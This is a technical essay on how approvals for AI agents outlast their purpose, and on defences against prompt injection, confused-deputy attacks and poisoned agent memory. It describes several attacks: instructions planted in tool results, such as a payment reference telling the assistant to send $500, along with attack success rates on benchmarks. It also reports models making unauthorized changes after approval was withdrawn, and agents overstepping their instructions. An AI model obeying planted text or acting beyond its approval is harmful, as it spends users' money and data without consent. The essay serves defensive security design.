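*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approval flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In five of them, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. In one, a user had approved a command that runs a script, and the agent ran it again under the same approval after the script's contents had changed. In another, an organization tightened its policy while an action was waiting in a queue, and the action still ran.

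In the other 12 cases nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the agent did. For example, some prompts left out part of the command, and one product applied an approval for one folder to a different folder. These are failures of *S*, and no expiry rule would have prevented them. The advisories show what can go wrong, but 13 of the 17 concern a single product, OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how often these failures happen.

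### What "always allow" saves

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and they usually ask before doing anything risky. Many prompts also offer to remember the answer. Zhang and colleagues read the source code of eight coding agents to find out what they remember, and then tested each one to confirm it. Four can turn an approval into a rule that applies to later tasks:

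| Agent | What the saved rule covers | Actions that no longer need approval after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Every use of the same tool, such as the command line | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Every command that runs the same program | 84% |
| Codex | Every command that begins with the same words | 12% |
| OpenCode | The same command in the same project | 11% |

Of the other four, Cline and Continue rely on general settings, OpenHands keeps approvals only within one conversation, and Aider saves only refusals.

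To calculate the last column, Zhang and colleagues collected the approvals from a series of ordinary programming tasks and applied the resulting rules to actions from other tasks. The figure after *h* tasks is

*E*(*h*) = Pr(the action runs unasked after *h* tasks | it needed approval at the start)

Goose reached 100% after one task. Gemini CLI went from 12% after one task to 44% after two. When a user approved `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who may read one file, Gemini CLI saved a rule covering every `chmod` command. Codex saves more of the command but omits the task, project and reason, so its rule also applies in projects the user had not opened when she agreed.

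Wide rules matter most when somebody plants an instruction in text that the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues tested this on six models with 508 cases from AgentDojo, comparing agents starting with no approvals to agents with approvals from up to 64 earlier, harmless tasks. They chose those tasks without checking whether the approvals would help the attack. The table shows the attack success rate for the most vulnerable model under each kind of rule, after 64 tasks.

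| What a saved approval covers | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The tool | 35.1% |
| A group of resources, such as all addresses at one email domain | 11.6% |
| One exact resource, such as a single account | 3.9% |
| Only the current task | 0% |

The saved approvals changed what the software allowed, while most models attempted about as many harmful actions as before. GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action in 36.8% of cases with a fresh start and 40.8% after 64 tasks. By then, tool-wide approvals let 99.5% of its attempts run unasked, and 68.7% of those achieved the attacker's goal. Multiplying the three gives the overall rate:

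0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 ≈ 0.279

Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of zero under every rule because it almost never attempted the action.

Both zero scores depend on the test's design. Approvals limited to the current task scored zero because every harmful action lay outside that task. The fresh start scored zero because the software blocked every action that needed approval, as if the user always said no. Real users often say yes, so asking again could have lowered the score by at most 35.1 percentage points.

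Saved approvals also raised attack success in real products, by an average of 24.9 points across 55 cases on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose.

### A build script that changes

Exact matching still let some attacks through because it compares only names. A later task can use the same resource for a different purpose, or what the name refers to can change.

Suppose a developer named Ben asks a coding agent on Monday to build his company's website. The agent proposes running `python3 build.py`. Ben reads the script, sees that it only assembles the pages in a local folder, and clicks "always allow". On Thursday a colleague adds a step to `build.py` that publishes the finished pages. On Friday Ben asks the agent to check whether a half-written page builds. The agent runs the same command without asking for approval, and the page goes live.

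Ben had agreed to what the script did on Monday, but the rule recorded only its name. The later command was identical to the one he approved, and no attacker was involved. The table shows how four kinds of rule would handle different commands on Friday. The last kind also stores a fingerprint of the script.

| What the agent wants to run | Rule for the tool | Rule for the program | Rule for the exact command | Exact command and fingerprint |
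|---|---|---|---|---|
| `python3 build.py`, nothing changed | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `git push` | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `python3 report.py` | Runs | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| `python3 build.py`, script changed | Runs | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| `python3 build.py`, script unchanged, but a file it loads has changed | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

OpenClaw's fix for the changed script works like the last column. It compares the script with a snapshot taken when it was approved. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this check is worth the effort. When a script's contents had changed but its name had not, saved approvals raised attack success by 30 points in Codex, 60 in Gemini CLI and 90 in Goose, although only two of the 55 cases involved such a change.

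The last row shows the limit of this fix. The agent could also fingerprint every file the script loads, the Python program itself and the settings. But *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that an approval tied to the exact state of everything would also end after many harmless changes. In a busy project, Ben would get a new prompt whenever someone corrected a comment, and he might soon switch to a rule that allows the whole tool.

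### People who click yes

There is a serious case for approvals that last, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

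The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ben would. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. But even if the true refusal rate were well above 5%, frequent prompts would still not look like good protection.

Many users already bypass approval prompts. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for example by showing the name of a script but not what it would do.

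These users do not necessarily want fewer limits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and advise developers not to treat it as a stable preference. If Ben approves 50 commands in a row, the software should not infer that he would approve the next one.

Asking people to decide in advance doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third group set rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading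 private data.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the third group blocked fewer of the unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points below the first group and 14.5 below the second. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until a prompt appeared, and they usually approved the action then. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't say why people in the third group approved more.

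Fatigue does not affect an automated reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six of those it missed, so together they would have stopped 943. The software developer Willison agrees that the check is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still misses 11%.

Automated review also has trouble with old approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test, the automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as covering the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, a request that didn't clearly include overwriting the project's history.

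Approval prompts may work better for larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of that gap may be because plans are more often wrong. Still, the gap suggests asking Ben once about the whole job and asking again only when something important changes.

### Approvals that end with the task

An approval can end when the work that required it is finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents. Before the task starts, somebody writes a contract that lists the files the agent may use from the beginning, any others it may request, and the events that end each extra permission.

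In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. It starts with access to `api.py` and the matching tests.
2. It finds that it also needs `serialization.py` and requests access. The contract allows this, so PORTICO gives it a temporary handle for the file.
3. The agent edits the file.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle.
5. If the agent tries to use the handle again, PORTICO refuses.

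PORTICO runs the tests itself, so the agent can't fake the result. The agent can't end or extend the permission just by writing that it has finished a subtask. By the same principle, claims in the conversation can't change Maria's session record.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that never cancelled a permission. Both completed all ten tasks in the main test. When the agent later tried to read the extra file again, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the copy allowed all ten. This difference follows from the design, so the drop in completed runs in other tests is more informative. In a larger set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools. In a test on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts had ended a permission too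 early, and some agents failed to ask for it again. Nobody measured how long the contracts took to write.

With this kind of limit, Ben's approval would have ended with Monday's build, and the agent would have asked again on Friday. The limit works less well for Maria's rent, because the bank can't observe the event that ends the task. When she sets up the payments, the bank could ask her when her lease ends and use that date for *T*.

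### Checking again at the last moment

Another option is to keep the approval but check immediately before each action that it still applies. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro sets five conditions for this. The approval must still be in force, the facts behind it must still be true, and any prerequisite steps must be complete. The request must also be exactly what the user approved and arrive by a route that is still permitted.

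All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose Maria approves a single $900 payment when the bank's record of her landlord is at version 7. The landlord's account number changes, which makes it version 8. Maria approves a payment to the new account, then has doubts and cancels that second approval. If the bank checks the conditions separately, it finds an approval in force (the first) and an approval that matches the current record (the second), and it pays. Yet no approval in force covers the new account. The faulty check is

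for every condition, some approval meets it

and the correct one is

some approval meets every condition

Web developers already handle part of this with the `If-Match` header. A program sends the version of the record it read along with its update, and the server refuses the update if the record has changed since. But in Santos-Grueiro's tests, this let an update through when the owner had withdrawn the approval without changing the record. Looking up the approval shortly before the update caught that case, but missed withdrawals that came between the lookup and the update. The reliable method is to check the approval and make the change in one step. When another service holds the approval, that service can issue a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact change, but the permit remains valid until it expires even if the user withdraws the approval.

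Agents can't do this checking on their own. Santos-Grueiro told five models that they could make a change only while its approval and the conditions it depended on still held, then altered the approval or one of the conditions during the task. The table shows unauthorized changes in 36 runs for three of the models.

| Model | No warning | Warning message | A tool for looking up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
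| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Warnings worked very well for the stronger models, so a bank should send them. The lookup tool helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did, but Qwen never did. Even a model that always uses the tool will miss an approval withdrawn just after it looks. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval but doesn't check again before it acts. In tests where something changed during the pause, it made all 28 unauthorized changes. Adding a check at the moment of action stopped all of them.

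In a separate speed test, checking an approval, issuing a permit and making the change typically took about 50 milliseconds altogether. Unnecessary refusals are a bigger problem than this delay. In one test, each model sent two approved updates to the same record together. The first update changed the version number, so the service refused the second. When 16 programs tried to update one record at once, only one succeeded each time. A bank can avoid some of these refusals by tying Maria's approval to the landlord's account number rather than the whole record, which might change when somebody corrects his postcode.

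### Deciding which changes matter

Somebody has to choose these facts in advance. Zhang and Zhang suggest listing, when the user gives the approval, which kinds of change it may survive. They name six areas to consider:

- the agent's model, instructions or memory
- its tools and credentials
- the subagents it may use
- the stage of the task
- the sources whose text can influence it
- the checks that limit it

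The fourth is easy to overlook. When Ben's agent moves from testing a page to publishing it, the model and tools stay the same, but mistakes become much harder to undo.

They also set a ceiling that nothing the agent does can raise. If *B* is the set of actions within the ceiling and *P* is what the agent would like to be able to do, it gets at most

*P* ∩ *B*

An agent with a good record can gain more freedom within *B*, but only a new approval from the user can change *B* itself. This is a sensible answer to approval fatigue, because a long series of careless clicks can't gradually widen the limit. Zhang and Zhang prove that the limit holds if every action passes through a check that the agent can't alter. They have not measured how often such a system would interrupt people.

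The remedies fail in different ways:

| Remedy | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | A tired user approves a harmful action | Many prompts |
| Limit the approval to one resource | The contents behind the name change | More prompts than a rule for the whole tool |
| Limit it to one task | The agent does harm within the task | Unfinished work when a permission ends too early |
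| Check the circumstances again | A fact that nobody listed changes | Refusals after harmless changes |

The best protection for Ben is a check on the publishing service itself. His agent can then build pages without asking, but publishing needs his approval whichever command triggers it. *Options, Not Clicks* offers a compromise for other commands. According to Yan, its system reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments.

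Maria's bank can store the landlord's account number, the amount and the end date of the lease, and pay without asking her while all three still apply. If the account number changes, the bank should ask her again. Zhang and colleagues recommend that such a prompt show what has changed. Showing the old and new account numbers side by side gives Maria a reason to read the prompt.

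## Authenticated but not asked for: cross-site requests, prompt injection and delegated authority

A valid login and a current credential let the bank identify which program is making a request and whose account it may use, but not who came up with the request. A stranger who can't steal Maria's credentials may still get a program that holds them to act for him.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. According to a summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, the compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the place for his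 output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines the name of a resource with permission to use it. In his example, a customer named the billing records as the compiler's output file. If the compiler had required a capability for that file, the customer could not have supplied one.

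### A request from another website

A browser can be a confused deputy too. Suppose Maria is logged in to her bank in one tab and opens a recipe page in another. The page contains a hidden form that sends a payment request to the bank. Her browser adds the bank's session cookie, as it would to any request to the bank, so the bank receives the request as part of her logged-in session.

This attack is called cross-site request forgery. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, by Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, traces it to authority that browsers attach to requests automatically. The attacker never sees the bank's reply, but *Sessions and authorization*, a guide for web developers, points out that he doesn't need to, because the request alone does the damage.

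Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, compared the defences of the time and proposed a new one. The most popular was a secret form token. The bank puts a hard-to-guess value in its own payment form and rejects any payment that arrives without it. The one-time token that catches a double click only has to be unique, but this one has to be secret and belong to Maria's session. The server can compute it from the session identifier *s* and a secret key *k*:

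token = MAC(*k*, *s*)

The browser lets the recipe page send requests to the bank but not read the bank's pages, so the recipe page can't get Maria's token. The attacker can get a token by logging in to his own account, but it won't match her session.

Developers often made mistakes with these tokens. NoForge, a tool for adding them to existing sites, put the token into every link on a page, including links to other websites. The owners of those websites could then forge requests.

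The server can also check which site a request came from. Browsers already sent a `Referer` header with the full address of the previous page, but some networks removed it for privacy. Barth and colleagues ran a test through adverts in 283,945 page views. They found that a site requiring the header would have turned away about 3% to 11% of users on unencrypted connections, but at most 0.22% on encrypted ones. They proposed an `Origin` header that names only the site, which browsers have since adopted. A newer header, `Sec-Fetch-Site`, shows whether a request came from another site.

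Finally, the bank can give its cookie a `SameSite` attribute, which makes the browser omit the cookie from most requests that other sites start. Under the common `Lax` setting, the browser still sends the cookie when somebody follows a link, so the bank must never let a link alone trigger a transfer. Browser makers tried to make `Lax` the default, but according to the article *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, this mostly failed because it broke too many sites, especially their logins. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, treats `SameSite` as a supplement to another defence.

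Barth and colleagues also describe the reverse attack, in which a malicious page logs the victim in to the attacker's account. In one example, a shopper unknowingly adds her credit card to a dishonest merchant's PayPal account. An agent could make a similar mistake if an attacker connected it to his own cloud storage and Maria then asked it to save her tax return.

### Prompt injection as misuse of a valid session

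Suppose Maria's general-purpose assistant has an access token that lets it read her bank transactions and make payments. She asks it to send her sister half of what her sister last paid her. Her sister last paid her $120, so the right amount is $60. To find the amount, the assistant requests her recent payments. One is a $1 payment from a stranger, and its reference field contains an instruction to send $500 to his account. If the assistant follows that instruction, the bank receives a payment order with a valid token and the right scope.

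The argument that a credential is not enough has four premises, and each holds for the agent as well as the browser:

| Premise | Browser | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The program holds a credential that allows many actions | The session cookie | The access token |
| It handles material from strangers | Web pages | Tool results |
| That material can cause a request | A hidden form submits itself | The model follows a planted instruction |
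| The program attaches the credential whatever caused the request | The browser adds the cookie | The agent's software adds the token |

A valid credential therefore doesn't show that Maria wanted the payment. Longer identifiers and stronger logins don't help, because the stranger never has to pretend to be her.

This defence is harder to apply to agents. A form token depends on a fifth premise, that hostile material can cause a request but cannot read or use the token. Browsers ensure this by keeping sites apart. In an agent, the stranger's text reaches the model that chooses the agent's actions. If the token is in the context, the model can copy it into the stranger's payment. If the agent's software adds the token outside the context, it will add it to any payment the model proposes. The bank accepts the payment either way. Checking the origin also fails, because the $60 and $500 payments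 both come from Maria's assistant and no header records which sentence led to each call.

Cross-site scripting is a closer parallel to prompt injection. An attacker gets a script into the bank's page, where it can read and use the form token. Barth and colleagues exclude this attack because defences against request forgery do not try to stop it. Websites prevent cross-site scripting by encoding untrusted text so that browsers display it but never run it as code. This works because programming languages have fixed rules for where code begins and ends. Models have no such rules for instructions, and Leong's tests showed that they may obey even a calm request that claims no authority.

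The bank can still apply the principle behind the form token by asking for evidence that hostile material could not have supplied. For an agent, a good source is what Maria asked for before the agent read anything else.

### Why narrower scopes are not enough

An ordinary OAuth scope lets the assistant make transfers but doesn't specify which ones. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that finer scopes can't fully solve this. A $500 limit stops large thefts, but it would still let the assistant pay $499 when Maria asked it to pay $100. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application ask for permission to pay a specific sum to a specific person. That would work well for the $900 rent, but if Maria asks the assistant to send half of her sister's last payment, the amount has to be looked up before the application can request permission to pay it.

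Another option is a handwritten list of permitted actions for each task, as in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026). The service checks every call against the list, which the model can't extend. This is practical for jobs that a company repeats every day, but Maria's requests are different each time. Progent, PAuth and CaMeL try to derive the limits from the request itself.

### Progent: a policy that shrinks by default

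Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a check between the agent and its tools. For Maria's request, it could work like this:

1. A language model reads her request and the list of tools, and writes a policy. The agent may list her payments and may pay her sister any amount.
2. The agent lists the payments. The policy model reads the result and proposes a new policy that limits the amount to $60.
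3. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, compares the two policies.
4. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the current policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and needs approval otherwise. If the stranger's text persuades the policy model to add his account, the solver classifies this as an expansion. The policy model can make mistakes, but it can't add a permission without approval.

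With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the policy. When a careful reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent, with at most a marginal drop for some models.

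Other researchers' results are less favourable. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of replay defences, Progent let some unauthorized first actions through. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the guarantees depend on correct policies, and that planted text might loosen those policies during an update. The solver addresses the risk from planted text if somebody refuses the harmful expansion.

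The solver can also approve a harmful narrowing. If the first policy allows any amount and planted text causes the policy model to limit the amount to $600, the new policy is a subset of the old one and takes effect automatically. Maria's sister then gets ten times too much. The rule guarantees only that the agent gains no permissions, so the first policy has to be strict.

Progent also cannot stop attacks that stay within the task. Shi and colleagues excluded from their evaluation two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel.

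### PAuth: the bank works out what to expect

In PAuth, the system Sharma and colleagues propose, the bank does the checking. Maria signs the text of her request, and the assistant's software sends it to the bank. A language model at the bank translates it into a short program, without access to her transactions or any other outside text. Ordinary code then extracts a rule for the payment:

pay(sister, *last payment from sister* / 2)

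The bank accepts $60 to her sister and asks Maria about anything else, including $61.

If her sister's $120 had gone to an account at a different bank, the paying bank would have to rely on the assistant for that figure. PAuth solves this with envelopes. The other bank returns the figure together with a description of where it came from, and signs both:

⟨120, *last payment from sister*⟩

The paying bank checks the signature, halves the figure and compares the result with the proposed payment. The assistant can't change the $120 without invalidating the signature.

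Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing the payee or skipping a condition. It accepted every task and blocked every wrong call, but the researchers had first added missing details to vague tasks. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without a question and the other 29 led to a question. Translating a request cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and every service pays this separately.

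"Blocked" here means that the system showed the user an approval request. PAuth's request names the specific action, such as sending $500 to a named account, so Maria is more likely to notice the problem than she would be with a general request for permission. But people who see many approval requests often accept dangerous ones, so a blocked call may still go ahead.

The rules can also be looser than the request. In one test, a user asks the agent to refund the 10.00 he has just received from a friend. The published rule allows a refund to whoever sent a recent payment of 10.00. If a colleague had sent the same amount that day, the rule could have allowed a refund to the wrong person. Two of the researchers checked the rules for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful, which suggests such gaps are easy to miss.

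Checking a task also reduces privacy, because the service has to see the task to check it. In the tested version, the software sent the full text of the request to every connected service, so Maria's bank would also read the part about her doctor.

### CaMeL: a plan that strangers can't change

CaMeL, a design from 2025, protects the agent's plan. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the system uses the user's trusted request to work out the steps and how data moves between them. For Maria's request, the plan is to find her sister's last payment, halve it and send the result to her sister. The stranger's text can't add a step because the plan handles it only as data, and further rules restrict where data from untrusted sources may go.

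The table shows how each system treats three possible payments.

| Payment | Ordinary access token | Progent | PAuth | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 to her sister | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| $600 to her sister | Runs | Runs unless the policy already limits the amount | The bank asks Maria | Not in the plan |
| $500 to the stranger | Runs | Needs approval | The bank asks Maria | Not in the plan |

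Progent, PAuth and CaMeL all have trouble when a request refers to instructions somewhere else. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent has to read the email before anyone can know which tools it needs. Progent then has to expand its policy. PAuth prompts the user about the resulting actions, unless the assistant copies the details into the request and the user signs the new version. That works only if the user reads the new version carefully, because a misled assistant could copy in the wrong details. CaMeL's fixed plan suits such a task badly, and Shi and colleagues list its effect on task completion and the need to rebuild the agent among its drawbacks.

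The systems also differ in who can rely on them. CaMeL works inside the agent, and Progent usually runs beside it. Maria's bank can't see whether an outside assistant uses either one, or whether someone has switched it off. Of the three, only PAuth gives the bank its own check, although the bank would have to run a language model for it. The bank would also need its record of used approvals because, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could replay an authorized call from another session.

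### Tokens for one service only

Authority becomes harder to control when one program passes it to another. Suppose Maria's assistant uses a budgeting service, which reads her transactions from the bank. If the assistant's token for the budgeting service also worked at the bank, whoever ran the budgeting service could use the token there.

Audience restriction prevents this by making each token valid for only one named service. Under the current Model Context Protocol rules, a client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject any token issued for another server. The login services that issue the tokens must also support audience restriction, and not all of them do.

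The rules also forbid the budgeting service from forwarding the assistant's token to the bank. The budgeting service must get a separate token from the bank's own login service. Otherwise, the bank would see only the assistant's token and could not limit the budgeting service or cut it off without also cutting off the assistant.

A server that connects clients to another company's service can also become a confused deputy. Some of these servers use one fixed identity with that company for all their clients. If Maria has already approved that identity, the company may not ask her again when a stranger's program connects through the server. MCP therefore requires the server to get her consent separately for each newly registered client before sending her to the other company.

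### Permissions that can only narrow

Maria's assistant may delegate the $60 payment to a subagent. It shouldn't share its own token, because that token allows any payment, but asking the bank for a new token each time would be slow. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a credential that any holder can restrict without contacting the issuer.

A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and a chain of message authentication codes. The bank starts with a secret key *k* and a public identifier *id*:

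*t*₀ = MAC(*k*, *id*)

The assistant receives the macaroon with *t*₀ and adds two caveats:

*t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, "payee = sister")
*t*₂ = MAC(*t*₁, "amount = 60")

It gives the subagent the identifier, both caveats and *t*₂, but not *t*₀ or *t*₁. The subagent can add another caveat by using *t*₂ as the next key. It can't remove one, because it would need an earlier code, and nobody can compute *t*₁ from *t*₂. The bank recomputes the chain from *k* and accepts the payment only if every caveat holds.

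If *Rᵢ* is the set of actions that the *i*th holder's caveats allow, then the last holder in a chain of *n* can do at most

*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

So a misled subagent can't send the stranger $500, but a misled assistant still can, because its own macaroon allows any payee and it could narrow a copy to the stranger's account. The bank therefore needs to limit the assistant's macaroon as well. Caveats also have to state fixed conditions, as Sharma and colleagues point out, so the assistant must work out the $60 before it can add the limit.

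Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so a thief can use one within its caveats. Only the bank has *k*, so other services can't check the codes. Birgisson and colleagues also describe a public-key version that other services can check.

### An approval passed on by an agent

Suppose a travel-booking agent sends a payment agent the message "Maria has approved $600 for the hotel." This may be true, or the booking agent may have misunderstood Maria, relied on an old conversation or followed instructions on the hotel's website. The payment agent can't tell which from the message.

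In the notation of authorization logic, the payment agent has received

*A* says (*Maria approves x*)

where *A* is the travel agent and *x* is the payment. This does not imply

*Maria approves x*

unless *A* has the power to approve *x* for her. Without that power, the message is only a report. A signature from the travel agent proves that the travel agent sent the report, and sending it through five more agents adds nothing.

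Maria can give an agent limited power to approve things. If she tells her bank that the travel agent may approve hotels up to $200, the payment agent's software can accept the travel agent's approval of a $150 room. The software should find that permission in the bank's records, not in the travel agent's message. For the $600 room, it needs evidence from Maria herself, such as an entry in the bank's table of approvals or a confirmation she signed on her phone.

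Macaroons support this with third-party caveats. The bank can add a condition that each payment needs a fresh proof from its approval service, which issues one only after Maria confirms. The travel agent can present this proof but can't create it. PAuth applies a similar rule to data. The services that produce a value sign its envelope, but an agent's own envelopes have no signature, so an agent's claim about Maria's balance does not count as evidence.

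### What a signature on a handoff secures

Instructions can also change as agents hand work to each other. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested whether signatures help prevent this. One agent reads a user's request and lists its requirements. Each requirement has an exact quotation from the request and a condition that code can check, such as two budgets together staying under a limit. Two other agents work on parts of the task, and a final agent combines their proposals. Code then checks the final decision against the list. In one version, trusted software also signs the list as soon as it is ready.

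The researchers either altered the list on its way to the other agents or planted one line in the request before the first agent read it. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's real requirements.

| Model | Unsigned list, altered on the way | Signed list, altered on the way | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, line planted before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
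| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

The zeros are expected, because the signature let the software detect and reject every altered list. The software then did nothing, which kept the user safe but left the task unfinished. Without a signature, the checking code enforced the attacker's version of the list.

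Signing can't correct a wrong list, and in every harmful decision in the last column, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. Matching each item to an exact quotation didn't help, because the text that the software searched for quotations included the planted line. In tests with Qwen3-8B that used a signed list of the correct requirements, no harmful decision went through.

The tasks were artificial and the models small, so the percentages may not apply to the best current agents. The signed list's effect on task completion also varied by model. With no attack, gpt-oss-20b completed 97.2% of tasks correctly with an ordinary structured handoff but only 63.9% with a signed list, mostly because it often failed to produce a usable list. Qwen3-8B completed 43.8% with either method.

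Chen and colleagues then designed checks to run before signing. These separate the user's own words from forwarded text and look for requirements missing from the list. On the recorded runs, the checks stopped every harmful decision caused by a planted line, but they also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests. The researchers drew some of the word lists from the attacks themselves, so new attacks would probably get past the checks more often. They also recommend showing the user any requirement that authorizes an irreversible action before signing it, but did not test this.

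For Maria's hotel, the bank can do this with the screen it already uses for payments. The bank takes the payee and the $600 from the proposed payment, shows them to her and stores her answer itself. The payment then doesn't depend on any agent's account of what she wanted.

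## Long-term memory and claims that outlast the session

An agent can also misreport what Maria wanted because of a note it saved weeks earlier. Agent memory is text or data that software saves in one session and places in the context of later ones. The bank's agent can use it to remember that Maria likes short answers, but it also means that a mistake at turn 5 of one chat can affect payments long after her login has expired.

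*PersistBench* (2026) describes the memory of a user *u* as a set of short statements

*M*ᵤ = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ}

In the simplest design, the context of a new session is

*p* = *M*ᵤ ‖ *q*

where *q* is the user's new message and ‖ joins the texts. Some products save statements after any turn and others at the end of a session. When a store is too large for the context, software searches it and adds only the entries that best match the request.

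Ding and colleagues use a broader term, persistent state, which also covers permissions, credentials, unfinished tasks and records of past actions. Trusted code writes the bank's session record, but a model usually decides what goes into memory, working from context that strangers can write to.

### Hostile text that waits

In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves a script on a website, for example in a forum comment, and the script runs in the browser of everyone who later opens the page. Text planted in an agent's memory can have a similar effect. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on an August 2026 threat model from the security company Forcepoint. In this model, an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact", then retrieves and trusts it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

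The comparison fails in several ways, most of which make memory harder to defend. Encoding makes a hostile comment harmless, but a memory entry has no harmless form because its purpose is to influence the model. Even an ordinary false sentence can mislead an agent. Deleting the comment removes the script, but the agent's software may have merged a false memory entry into a summary before the entry is deleted. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it.

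A browser runs the script on every visit, but the agent may never retrieve the entry, or the model may ignore it. This helps the defender, but it also makes the problem harder to find, since a few normal conversations don't show that the memory is clean.

### Three ways a memory can be wrong

| Fault | What the bank's software saved | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim of authority | "Maria has approved Northside Ltd as a payee", taken from the reference on a stranger's $1 payment | The agent pays an invoice from Northside without asking her |
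| A true claim that has gone stale | "Maria's daily limit is $2,000", which was correct in March | She lowers the limit to $500 in May, but the agent still plans a $2,000 payment |
| Another user's data | "The landlord's account number ends in 4471", from Maria's chat | A different customer asks the agent to pay his landlord, and the search returns Maria's entry |

These faults need different remedies. Proving that Northside's reference is false would not help with the daily limit, which was true when the software saved it. In the last row, the entry is still true and both customers have logged in correctly.

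A false claim of authority can arise without an attacker. If Maria asks how she could add Northside as a payee, and the model's summary says that she added it, the summary records a permission that nobody gave. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies whether permissions survive this kind of rewriting unchanged, by comparing an agent's memory with a hidden ledger of the permissions people granted.

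### False memories in working agents

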